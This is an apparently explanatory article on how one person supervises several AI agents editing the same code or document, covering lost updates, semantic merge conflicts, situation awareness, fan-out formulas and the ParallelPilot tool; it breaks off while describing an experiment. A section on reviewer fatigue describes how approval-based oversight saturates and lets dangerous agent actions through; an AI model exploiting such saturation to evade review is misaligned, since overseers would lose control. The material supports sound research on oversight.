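# Human supervision of AI agents that edit the same documents and code at the same time

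## What a supervisor has to keep track of when several agents edit one thing

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as opening files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the results. An agent can work for minutes or hours without human input, so people have begun to run several at once. These agents often edit the same thing, such as a codebase, a report or a design file. The supervisor is the person who assigns the tasks, follows the work, steps in when it goes wrong and is responsible for the result.

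The best records of how often agents' work overlaps come from software. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposals to add a set of changes to a project) that coding agents submitted to 2,807 projects. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two agent-written proposals were open at once, and 79.4% of the proposals overlapped with another one. In nearly all the overlapping pairs, both proposals came from the same product, so the usual case is several runs of one tool. The figures probably overstate how much agents work simultaneously, since a proposal can stay open for days after the agent has finished. They also don't show how many of the overlapping agents were supervised by the same person.

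Suppose a developer looks after the software of an online shop. All of it sits in one repository, a folder of files with a record of every change to them. She starts three agents. One is to speed up price look-ups by keeping recently requested prices in memory, in what programmers call a cache. Another is to add a function that changes many prices in one go, for sales. The third is to write the documentation for the pricing system. The caching agent and the bulk-update agent both have to edit the same file, prices.py. The documentation agent leaves that file alone, but its text depends on what the file does, and after ten minutes it stops with a question that she hasn't noticed. (The two pricing changes come from an example by Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*; the rest is illustration.)

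*ParallelPilot* (2026) drew on a study of 14 developers who regularly run coding agents in parallel. These developers missed moments when an agent stalled or needed input, and they lost track of which session was working on which feature.

### How an edit disappears

The simplest thing that can go wrong in prices.py is a lost update. It takes four steps.

| Step | Caching agent | Bulk-update agent | prices.py on disk |
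|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads version 1 | | Version 1 |
| 2 | Works on its copy | Reads version 1 | Version 1 |
| 3 | Saves version 1 plus the cache | Still works from version 1 | Version 2, with the cache |
| 4 | Has finished | Saves version 1 plus the bulk function | Version 3, with the bulk function and no cache |

The cache was lost without either agent deleting it, because the bulk-update agent saved a complete file that it had built from version 1, which had no cache. The result is valid code, so no error message appears. If the developer opens the file to check the latest work, she finds the bulk function she asked for. The only symptom is that price look-ups are as slow as they were the day before, and to notice this she would have to remember that they should have become faster.

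*Contract-Coding* (2026) describes a system in which several agents generate a codebase together, and treats lost updates as a risk of running them in parallel. The system waits until the whole group has finished, then collects the agents' changes to a shared specification, locates each change by its position in the common starting version, and keeps them all. If one agent has added a width to a component and another has added a colour, the component gets both, whereas a "last write wins" rule would discard one. Keeping both is safer against silent loss, but it leaves open whether the two additions belong together.

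People lose work to agents in the same way. Sim is a product that lets several people and an AI agent write in one document. Its engineers report that in their first version, each time the agent produced a bit more text, the software replaced the whole document with the new text and erased whatever a colleague had just typed. They say this worked fine as long as only one person was editing, which is presumably why early testing can miss this kind of fault.

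### Separate copies or one live document

Programmers have two technical answers to lost updates. One is isolation: each agent gets its own copy, and someone combines the copies later. In Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, a branch is a separate line of changes, and a worktree is an additional folder in which an agent can work on its branch without touching anyone else's files. To combine two branches, Git looks up their last common version and compares each branch with it. Where only one branch has changed a passage, Git takes the change. Where both have changed the same lines, it stops and reports a conflict for a person or an agent to settle. In the shop, the caching agent and the bulk-update agent would each work on a branch, and step 4 of the table could no longer erase step 3. (How developers use isolation in their daily work is a matter for a later section.)

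When agents work in isolation, their edits conflict only when they are merged. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by merging 716 pairs of overlapping pull requests, one pair per project. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. Of these conflicts, 26.8% arose because one side had edited a file that the other had deleted, and another 15.1% because both sides had created the same file with different contents. Both kinds are disagreements about what the project should consist of, so a supervisor can't settle them by picking the better line.

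Letting the agents message each other does not remove the problem either, at least in tests of somewhat older models. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same starting code. The agents worked in separate environments and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, models from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features alone. Messaging made merge conflicts much rarer but did not raise the success rate. The researchers chose features that were likely to conflict, so the 25% does not predict how often agents would succeed in ordinary work, but the difference between merging cleanly and working correctly is important for what follows.

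The other answer is live merging, in which all parties write to one document at the same time. The document is a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. Every participant holds a copy, and each edit travels to the others as a small operation ("insert this word after that one"). The design guarantees that all copies are identical once everyone has received the same operations. Sim uses a CRDT library called Yjs, which gives each piece of text its own identifier, so an insertion stays in the right place even if a colleague adds a paragraph above it.

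Sim's agent originally bypassed this machinery by replacing the whole document. Now, when the agent starts to write, the software makes a private copy of the document that no one else touches. Each new chunk of the agent's text changes the private copy, and the software works out the smallest edit that accounts for the change and sends only that edit to the live document. If the software compared the agent's text with the live document instead, it would treat a sentence that a colleague had just typed as a discrepancy and delete it.

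The engineers then tested the worst case they could think of, in which the agent rewrites the document and deletes a paragraph that a person is editing. They expected the person's words to be lost and wrote the test to match. The test failed because Yjs had kept the words and attached them to surviving text nearby. That is better than losing them, but someone still has to notice that a sentence is now in a place no one chose. This is a company's account of its own product, and it includes no user trials.

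*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) compared up to five agents writing small web applications in one live document with agents taking turns, over 600 runs. No merge failed, and working simultaneously ranged from 21.1% faster than taking turns to 39.4% slower, depending on the task. But the agents still declared the same thing twice or used mismatched data types. Based on a reading of 60 runs, the paper puts the rate of such clashes at 5–10%, yet the same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both kinds of task, so the paper shows that clashes occurred but doesn't reliably establish how often.

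### A clean merge of two incompatible decisions

In the shop example, the merged program would still be wrong even if the developer had done everything right. Both agents would have worked on separate branches and passed their tests, and Git would have merged the branches without a conflict because the agents had changed different lines.

Xia and colleagues trace the fault in three calls. A customer looks up an item that costs 100, and the program stores that price in the cache. The bulk function then writes the sale price of 80 to the database. The next customer looks up the item and sees 100, because the program reads the price from the cache. Each agent had made a sensible decision given the code it had. The caching agent had introduced a rule that any code which changes a price must also clear the cached copy, and had applied it to the only update function that existed. The bulk-update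 agent had started from a version without that rule.

Researchers on software merging drew these distinctions before coding agents existed. According to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), the older literature separates textual, syntactic, build and semantic interference, and tools such as Palantír warned programmers of conflicts before they merged. A textual conflict is the kind Git reports. A build conflict prevents the merged code from compiling, for instance because one side has added a required input to a function that the other side still calls the old way. In a semantic conflict, such as the stale price, the code merges and runs but does the wrong thing.

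Xia and colleagues measured how often agents' changes interfere, counting a failure only if a test passed with each change alone and failed with the two together. They first had agents redo pairs of past changes to Django, a widely used web framework, and one run in 834 showed interference. They then built tasks in which a scripted change altered a function while an agent, without access to that change, wrote code that had to call it. Of these runs, 105 of 108 (97%) failed. Neither number is a rate for everyday work, because the past changes had all been through human review, which had probably removed the incompatibilities, and the built tasks were designed to fail. The experiment does show that this kind of interference can occur in real code and that information helps prevent it. A short message describing the other change prevented failure in 82% of the runs. However, the message was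 complete and accurate, and it described finished work. Two agents in the middle of their tasks would not have such good information to exchange.

Some practitioners conclude that agents should not write in parallel at all. Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, first argued this in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, using the example of agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent draws the bird and another the background, and the two come out in different visual styles because neither agent had access to the other's choices. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the company now uses several agents on one task, and that this works best when only one agent writes and the others review or advise. Yan gives no figures on parallel writing, and Cognition has also released a version in which a managing agent divides a large job among others. Getting that to work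 took more effort than expected, partly because managing agents acted as if the others had information they lacked.

Until tools catch semantic conflicts reliably, catching them falls to the supervisor. She can only do so if she knows about both decisions.

### Situation awareness and workspace awareness

Research on situation awareness, or knowing what is going on, began with military pilots. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the model that most later work uses. The model has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. The paper named attention and working memory as critical limits on what an operator can take in.

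For the developer, perception means seeing that two agents have changed prices.py and that the documentation agent is waiting for an answer. A decent dashboard could show her both. Comprehension means understanding that the cache is only correct if every price change clears it, and that the bulk function doesn't clear it. She can't learn this from a list of edited files; she has to compare the two changes. Projection means foreseeing that customers will see old prices on the first day of a sale, and that the documentation agent, once she answers its question, will describe the pricing system incorrectly. She can fail at any level, and if she fails at perception, she can't do the other two.

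Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, adapted this idea to people who work together through a computer. They define workspace awareness as a person's up-to-the-moment understanding of what someone else is doing in their shared space, and they break it down into questions. Who is here, and who is doing that? What are they doing, what goal is it part of, and which object are they working on? Where are they working, what can they see, and what can they reach? Other questions concern the past, such as how an object came to be in its present state. The framework was designed for groups of two to five people, but most of the questions apply easily to agents. For an agent, "reach", the area in which a participant can change things, is the set of files it has permission to edit, which can be much larger than the set the supervisor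 is thinking about.

Their account of how people find the answers applies less well to agents. In a shared room, people watch each other's bodies, notice changes in the objects on the table (which Gutwin and Greenberg call feedthrough), and talk. Agents have no bodies to watch, so a supervisor has only messages and feedthrough. Isolation interrupts the feedthrough, because nothing in the shared version changes until an agent's branch is merged. Live merging restores it, as in Sim, where everyone with the document open sees the agent's text arrive. Gutwin and Greenberg point out that a system has little reason to show where each participant is if they always keep to their own areas, so agents working on entirely separate files need less watching. Agents working on separate copies of the same file need just as much watching, and supervisors may not realise that isolating them this way makes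 their work harder to see.

### Supervising without doing the work

Engineers call the developer's role supervisory control, in which the machine does the continuous work while a person sets the goals, monitors and intervenes. The role has a built-in weakness, however many machines the person supervises. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) class supervisory control itself as a form of out-of-the-loop performance, along with the passive processing of information.

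The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who hand a task to an automated system have trouble taking it back when the system fails. Endsley and Kiris list the suspected causes as loss of skill, reduced vigilance, complacency, changes in feedback from the task, and a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. They tested this with a task in which an expert system, an older kind of decision software, navigated for the operator. When the system failed, operators with low situation awareness also tended to decide more slowly. Operators' awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of lost awareness. Each operator worked with only one automated system, but the developer has three, and when the stale price is discovered she must reconstruct two changes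 she didn't write.

One proposed remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation, where a person and a computer share a task, as a way to keep the operator involved. A supervisor of several agents might do the equivalent by making the design decisions herself (whether there should be a cache, and which rule goes with it) and having the agents write the code. This would take more of her time, which she was trying to save by running three agents.

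Automation bias, a different weakness, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking, and it can affect someone who is paying close attention. The developer has passing tests on both branches and a merge without conflicts. These signals are accurate and together seem to justify approval, but none of them covers the interaction between the cache and the bulk function. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn, about a far more dangerous setting, that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight and that outputs which are valid on their own may conflict when combined. They identify the strain on supervisors as a problem but do not measure it, because that would take experiments with people.

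### How researchers measure awareness

Such experiments have to measure whether a supervisor knows what is going on. The best-established method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley devised. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays, asks questions about the situation and scores the answers against what was happening. In a flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each. They had to turn to the right to write so they could not see the instruments, and their score was the number of correct answers.

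An experimenter could freeze the developer's work during the morning and ask questions at all three levels. Which agents have changed prices.py since you started them? Which agent is waiting for you? What else must code now do when it changes a price? If you merge both branches and run a sale, what price will a returning customer see? The experimenter could find the correct answers to the easy questions in the repository's history. For the harder ones, the experimenter would have to plant the conflict in advance or work through the code more carefully than the participant did.

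Freezing the task suits simulators better than real work. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes the alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which people answer questions while the task continues. The meta-review *Measuring Situation Awareness* found SAGAT more sensitive than such real-time questions and better at predicting performance. It also found that all the evidence for SAGAT's validity came from a few earlier reviews, and it questions their independence. That concern is fair, because the publication list at SA Technologies includes a meta-analysis by Endsley comparing SAGAT with SPAM.

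The simplest method is to ask people how aware they felt. Their ratings can differ from their results on the freeze questions because people can't take into account what they never noticed. If the developer doesn't know that the bulk function bypasses the cache, she won't realize she has missed anything and may well give herself six out of seven. A colleague who has spotted the problem but is unsure how far it extends might know more and still give a lower rating. Ratings measure confidence, which matters because it affects how hard someone checks, but they can't replace a measure of knowledge. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis examined the divergence between objective and subjective measures.

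Results don't reliably show whether a supervisor understands the work, because a supervisor can approve a sound merge without understanding it or understand a bad one too late to stop it. Workload is separate from situation awareness but related to it. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that people who operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task lost roughly 20% of their situation awareness as their workload rose.

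How much weight a reported improvement deserves depends on how it was measured. Developers who tried *ParallelPilot*, a control panel for parallel coding sessions, reported better situational awareness while comfortably supervising more sessions at once. They were rating their own awareness, and a supervisor who had missed the stale price could have given the same rating.

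## How many machines one operator can supervise

Two decades before developers ran several coding agents at once, robotics researchers were asking how many machines one person can supervise. Flying a single military drone took several people, and the researchers hoped to have one person fly several drones. They produced a simple formula for the number, tested it on operators in simulations, and then found reasons the true number is lower than the formula predicts.

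### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the fact that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it. In their example, a simple robot travels in the direction the operator has set until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs, on average, to get it working well again. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working effectively, follows from these two times:

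fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain that the ratio in the formula is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the original robot runs alone, and the 1 stands for the original robot.

Suppose each robot can run alone for 15 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. The operator attends to robot A until minute 5, to B until minute 10, to C until minute 15 and to D until minute 20. By then A has been running alone for 15 minutes and needs attention again. She can therefore supervise 15 ÷ 5 + 1 = 4 robots. With a fifth, each round would take 25 minutes, and every robot would be idle for 5 minutes per round.

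Even four robots take up all of her time, since each needs a quarter of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three robots would already keep this operator busy 75% of the time, so although four is the maximum, a sensible workload would be closer to two.

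An operator can also supervise more robots if she accepts worse performance, because she can then leave each one alone for longer. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down has the same effect, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A high fan-out therefore doesn't guarantee that much work gets done.

Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a robot, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the command. The more robots there are, the longer it takes to choose one and work out its situation. They thought working out the situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. Software can choose the robot for the operator, but she may then need longer to work out its situation because she doesn't know why the software chose it.

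### Testing the formula on operators

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) had eight people search simulated mazes for ten targets, with 18 robots available. Of the three robot types, simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots tried to slide past it, and planning robots worked out a route around any obstacles within sensor range. Some participants in earlier trials had taken their pay without trying very hard, so the researchers made the experiment a race with cash prizes. They estimated fan-out as the average number of active robots. In later races they used mazes with fewer obstacles, and then a lower screen resolution that forced people to scroll.

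| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Better robots more than tripled fan-out, the number of robots a person could keep running at once, and an easier maze nearly doubled it again for the planning robots. The worse display reduced it by 16–23%. These large effects had nothing to do with the operators' abilities, so a figure for how many agents a person can supervise means little unless the task, agent and interface are also given.

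Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high, because human operators redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and set short goals for robots they didn't trust. For the same reason, how long a coding agent can run unattended is a poor guide to how long a careful supervisor will leave it alone.

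Counting active robots worked in the mazes because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal and the simulated robots never crashed. A coding agent can be active for an hour and build the wrong thing, so a count of running agents would overstate how many a developer has under control.

### Waiting for an operator who hasn't noticed

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the assumptions behind the original formula. Machines ask for help one at a time and get it immediately. The operator is never idle while a machine needs her, and she always turns to the right one. People don't work like this, so Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula:

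fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time is the time a machine waits because the operator is busy with another machine or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the second kind of delay to a loss of situation awareness. The time a machine waits while the operator works on its own problem counts as interaction time. If each robot in the earlier example queues for 1 minute and then goes unnoticed for 4, the operator can supervise two robots instead of four, since 15 ÷ (5 + 5) + 1 = 2.5.

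To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of them had flown aircraft, though none had operated drones in service. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The researchers gave each participant one of four displays:

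- a table of the schedule;
- the same schedule as a timeline;
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to avoid them;
- a timeline on which the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

On average, the drones waited 81.5 seconds while an operator worked on their problem, 35.0 seconds in a queue, and 263.7 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed the problem. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, the predicted capacity for the busier session fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with the veto display, where the software did most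 of the work.

The recommendations did not help as intended. Participants who had them spent their spare time smoothing out busy periods the software had predicted, and lost track of what the drones were doing in the meantime. Long queues built up towards the end of their sessions. A developer would be making the same mistake if she rearranged agents' task lists while an agent was waiting for her answer.

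With only three people per display, these comparisons are weak evidence, and Cummings and Mitchell say the small sample limits how far the results generalise. The differences in unnoticed waiting between the four displays weren't statistically significant overall. The waiting times also come from people supervising four drones. Someone supervising two would presumably have shorter queues and notice problems sooner, so using these times in the formula may underestimate her capacity.

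Operators' own opinions support this. In NASA research reported by Aerospace America, operators consistently said they couldn't monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation to handle the routine parts of a mission so that they could deal with emergencies. A consultant who heard the researchers present the work understood them to say that more than four aircraft would be a problem.

### Showing the operator an agent's plans and reasons

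A better display could reduce the time lost to unnoticed problems. Researchers call it agent transparency when a display shows the operator what an automated agent is doing and planning, why, and what outcomes it predicts. These three kinds of information correspond roughly to the three levels of situation awareness.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) reports an experiment in which participants commanded a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative, and the participant gave the orders. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. Performance improved with more transparency, without the slower responses and heavier workload that earlier research had found alongside such improvements. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues,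 2016) describes user tests in which people and agents together also performed better as transparency increased, and people became better at judging how far to trust the agent.

This is encouraging, but DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, counted only five studies that had varied the level of transparency and measured its effects. The multi-vehicle experiment also had only one agent giving advice, and participants read its reasons when they had a decision to make. A supervisor of eight agents would have eight sets of reasons to read. Reasons also can't help until she looks at the right agent, and most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came before that point.

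### Why a shared codebase lowers the number

Crandall and colleagues apply the formula to independent robots, which they define as robots that can't do each other's jobs and whose performance doesn't depend on one another. Agents that edit one codebase don't meet this definition. In the online shop, the bulk-update agent's work stopped being acceptable when the caching agent introduced its rule, even though nothing in the bulk-update agent's own session had changed. The new rule ended the bulk-update agent's neglect time, and the developer could have watched that agent continuously without finding out.

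The operator has to keep track of pairs of agents as well as individual agents, and the number of pairs rises much faster. With n agents there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 3 agents make 3 pairs and 8 agents make 28. Most pairs won't conflict, but if the 19.8% rate of merge conflicts that Xu and colleagues found among overlapping proposals from the same product applied to these pairs, eight agents would produce five or six conflicts, while three agents would often produce none. Semantic conflicts would add to these numbers.

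Suppose each agent runs alone for 19 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. The fan-out formula gives a limit of 20 agents. But suppose the supervisor also spends 1 minute comparing the changes of each pair of agents in every 20-minute round. Five agents need 5 minutes of attention and 10 minutes of comparison, which she can manage. Six need 6 and 15, which is a minute more than she has. The limit has dropped from 20 agents to 5, although each agent is as capable as before. In practice she would skip pairs that work on unrelated parts of the code, but she has to know which parts are unrelated. In the shop example, the documentation agent depended on prices.py even though it never touched that file.

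Fan-out is also harder to increase when a person must read what the machines produce. An operator can redirect a drone in a minute or two, but a developer may need far longer to review a change, and there is usually more to review the longer an agent has worked. If an agent's run doubles from 15 to 30 minutes and the review doubles from 5 to 10, the formula still gives a fan-out of 4. Olsen and Goodrich similarly warned that a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator gains nothing.

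Some differences favour the developer. A coding agent that has stopped with a question can usually wait harmlessly, whereas a neglected drone in the simulation could be flying through a threat area. The rest of the codebase keeps changing while the agent waits, though, so the answer it gets may be based on an outdated version. Agents working on one codebase also share much of their context. Olsen and Goodrich thought that switching between different types of robot was a serious problem because the operator has to recall what each type can do. A developer who moves from the caching agent to the bulk-update agent already remembers what is in prices.py, which she needs to know to spot the conflict.

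### A reviewer who gets tired

In the fan-out formula, an operator who attends to a machine always corrects it. Supervisors of AI agents often attend to them by approving their actions. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder or publishing new code, and waits for a person to allow it. A supervisor who gets too many requests may still answer them all on time but read them less and less carefully.

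Recent reports treat this kind of overload as a risk in its own right. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems. Richard and colleagues add that activity speeds up when agents delegate work to other agents, so a person has less time to step in after a failure and before its consequences.

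Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer tires. No human reviewer took part, and Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer gets worse.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model, helped by some fixed rules, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, and after that her chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, she would have an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at request 35 and a 20% chance from request 65 onwards.

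A dangerous action can therefore get through because the software never showed it to the reviewer, or because she was too tired to catch it. With a lower threshold, the software shows her more of the dangerous actions, but she is more likely to be too tired to catch them. Turan looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
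|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending the simulated reviewer every action was worse than letting some run unreviewed. Turan states that this follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, so the simulation can't count as evidence that people behave this way. It does show how a rule that seems cautious, such as "ask me about everything", can backfire if they do. The percentages deserve little weight because the labels are one person's judgement, the simulated reviewer never recovers by taking a break, and she makes no mistakes while fresh, though real people do.

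Under the same assumptions, running more agents reduces the quality of every later review. Suppose each agent makes ten requests and the reviewer's capacity is 25. She catches every dangerous action when there is one agent, but with four, her reliability falls to 70% by the fortieth request, whichever agent makes it. Approving actions one by one also would not have prevented the shop's stale price, because neither agent's edit was dangerous on its own.

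Software can handle routine requests and leave the risky ones to the supervisor. How much this helps depends on how well the software can tell them apart. Turan's software could not do so reliably on these hard cases. To stop every dangerous action from running automatically, it had to send the reviewer practically all the safe actions too. A stronger language model improved the sorting only slightly.

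## Developers running several coding agents in parallel

Developers who run several coding agents at once face much the same limits as drone operators, and they have improvised ways to cope. In June 2026, a team at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 of them, mostly researchers and research interns, about real projects where they had used parallel sessions. The team used what it learned to build ParallelPilot, the control panel mentioned earlier, and tested it with 16 developers in August.

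The interviewees started running agents in parallel because they were tired of waiting for one. An agent may take from a few minutes to an hour to produce a draft, according to GitHub's *how to orchestrate agents using mission control*, and developers can use a second session while they wait. The interviewees mostly mentioned small numbers of agents. Five of them kept two to four sessions side by side on the screen, and the researchers made three agents the default in their tool based on the interviews.

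All 14 developers said that keeping the sessions coordinated took real effort. One became so absorbed in the details of another window that they could no longer remember, or even find, the instructions for the agent in the first window. Questions from agents and error messages needed the fastest response, but developers missed these most often. They usually found out only when they happened to return to a session and saw that it was stuck. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators also lost most of their time to problems they hadn't noticed.

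### Five practices

The researchers sorted the developers' habits into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

Before starting any agent, the developers split a large goal into smaller tasks, and commonly chose one to follow closely and others to check later. They also prepared the information each agent would need. One developer always gave agents the specification, the state of the project, the plan and the work already done.

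Choosing what to run in parallel matters at least as much as preparing the agents. GitHub advises developers to run tasks one after another when the tasks depend on each other, when the work is unfamiliar, or when someone has to check assumptions between steps. An experiment without human supervisors supports this caution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 programming tasks to three coding products, once with permission to split the work among parallel sub-agents and once without. Among four benchmarks that involve building or extending whole programs, splitting the work raised the average share of tests passed by 4.3 percentage points on the one with the largest programs and lowered it by 8.3 points on the one with the smallest. On a further benchmark of single, bounded fixes, Claude Code solved 59% of the tasks with sub-agents and 83% without.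 Parallel runs also took longer on average for all three products. Developers may do better, because handing out tickets that a person has already written is easier than dividing up a single job, as an agent had to do in these runs.

Isolating means keeping sessions from interfering with one another. Eleven of the 14 developers divided the code or the tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output, and some also used branches and worktrees. Two ran parallel agents only on separate projects. One set no boundaries and resolved merge conflicts afterwards. Another found that reconciling overlapping work in one repository took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

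Li and colleagues found the same problem when they read all 1,062 runs that allowed sub-agents. They identified 804 coordination failures, a third of which (267) involved shared files or a shared environment. In 120 cases, an agent overwrote a deliverable. Separate worktrees would have prevented many of these failures, but not all. In one run, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test files, and one kept working with the other's files without any sign that they had changed. A worktree wouldn't have helped, because the folder was outside the project.

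Seven of the developers dealt with forgetting by logging decisions and results in text files, which they could read when they came back to a session or give to the next agent as background. One kept a file for each task, with the plan, the attempts so far, the progress and the remaining work. Another read a lot of these files and added, "I'm not looking at code." Reading the files is a quick way to catch up, but if an agent wrote them, the developer is relying on the agent's account of its own work.

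Ten of the developers arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, while the other four gave each agent the full screen and switched between them. Five of the ten split their main screen between the sessions, which left the windows so small that they could easily miss details. With either arrangement, developers often missed an update when they looked away for a moment.

Triaging is deciding which session needs attention now. The developers stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, reported an error or took suspiciously long. For example, they would check a deployment that was still running after ten minutes when it should have taken two or three. They looked for these signals by watching for a spinner to stop or clicking through the sessions one by one.

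### How ParallelPilot works

ParallelPilot runs alongside a developer's usual tools and supports all five practices. The developer first pastes in her tickets, which are short descriptions of the changes she wants, and attaches the code and any specifications. A language model then identifies two kinds of link between the tickets and draws them as a graph. In a shared-file conflict, two tickets change the same file, so two agents shouldn't work on them at the same time. In an output dependency, one ticket needs the result of another, so it has to be done second.

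In the researchers' example, a developer has five tickets in two projects. Two of the tickets, one to fix how a support portal splits its list into pages and one to add an export function, both change tickets.py, so the tool recommends doing them one after the other. In the second project, the tests for a retry function depend on how an agent builds that function, so they have to come later. The tool proposes a timeline with three agents and two rounds of work. The developer asks whether a fourth agent would speed things up, and the assistant explains that it wouldn't reduce the number of rounds. She can rearrange the plan. Each agent gets its own copy of the repository.

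A ticket in the second round can start as soon as the developer has confirmed the work it depends on, even if other agents are still working on the first round. Li and colleagues describe a run that shows why this is sensible. An agent had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line program and gave parts of it to 20 sub-agents. It then waited for all 20 to report back, assuming they had two hours. Only two had reported when time ran out. The agent never checked or combined the pieces, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

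In the online shop, the graph should show a shared-file conflict between the cache and the bulk function, since both tickets require changes to prices.py. The bulk-update agent would start only after the caching agent's work was in place, and would see in the code that any price change must clear the cached copy. That would probably have prevented the stale price. But the documentation depends on both changes and would have to come last, so none of the developer's three tasks could run in parallel. She would have to find unrelated tickets to keep the other agents busy. The plan is also a prediction made before anyone has written the code, so it can miss a conflict if an agent needs a file that no one expected.

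While the agents run, the tool logs each session in three layers. The bottom layer is the complete record of the conversation and the agent's activity. The middle layer is a medium-length "session memory" that a small language model writes from this record, covering the background, decisions, progress and main events. The top layer is a summary of about one line. A developer can follow the work through the summaries, open the session memory when something looks important, and check the full record if she doubts the memory.

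The summaries appear on a dashboard with a card for each task, in columns for finished, running and upcoming work. A blue card means the agent is working. If the agent asks a question, hits an error or does nothing for a long time, its card turns yellow and blinks, with a short explanation. In the researchers' example, the agent building the retry function asks whether to stop the whole import after repeated failures or skip the faulty record. The developer opens the agent's own window from the dashboard and answers there. When an agent reports that it has finished, its card turns green. The researchers stress that this does not verify that the work is correct, and the task moves to the finished column only after the developer has confirmed the result.

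### The experiment

All 16 participants had some experience with parallel agents, though only one reported being more than "somewhat experienced". Each worked on two small web applications, one for dating and one for shopping, using ParallelPilot for one and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. The researchers varied which tool and which application came first. When using Copilot, participants could plan with it, open several sessions, create worktrees and take notes.

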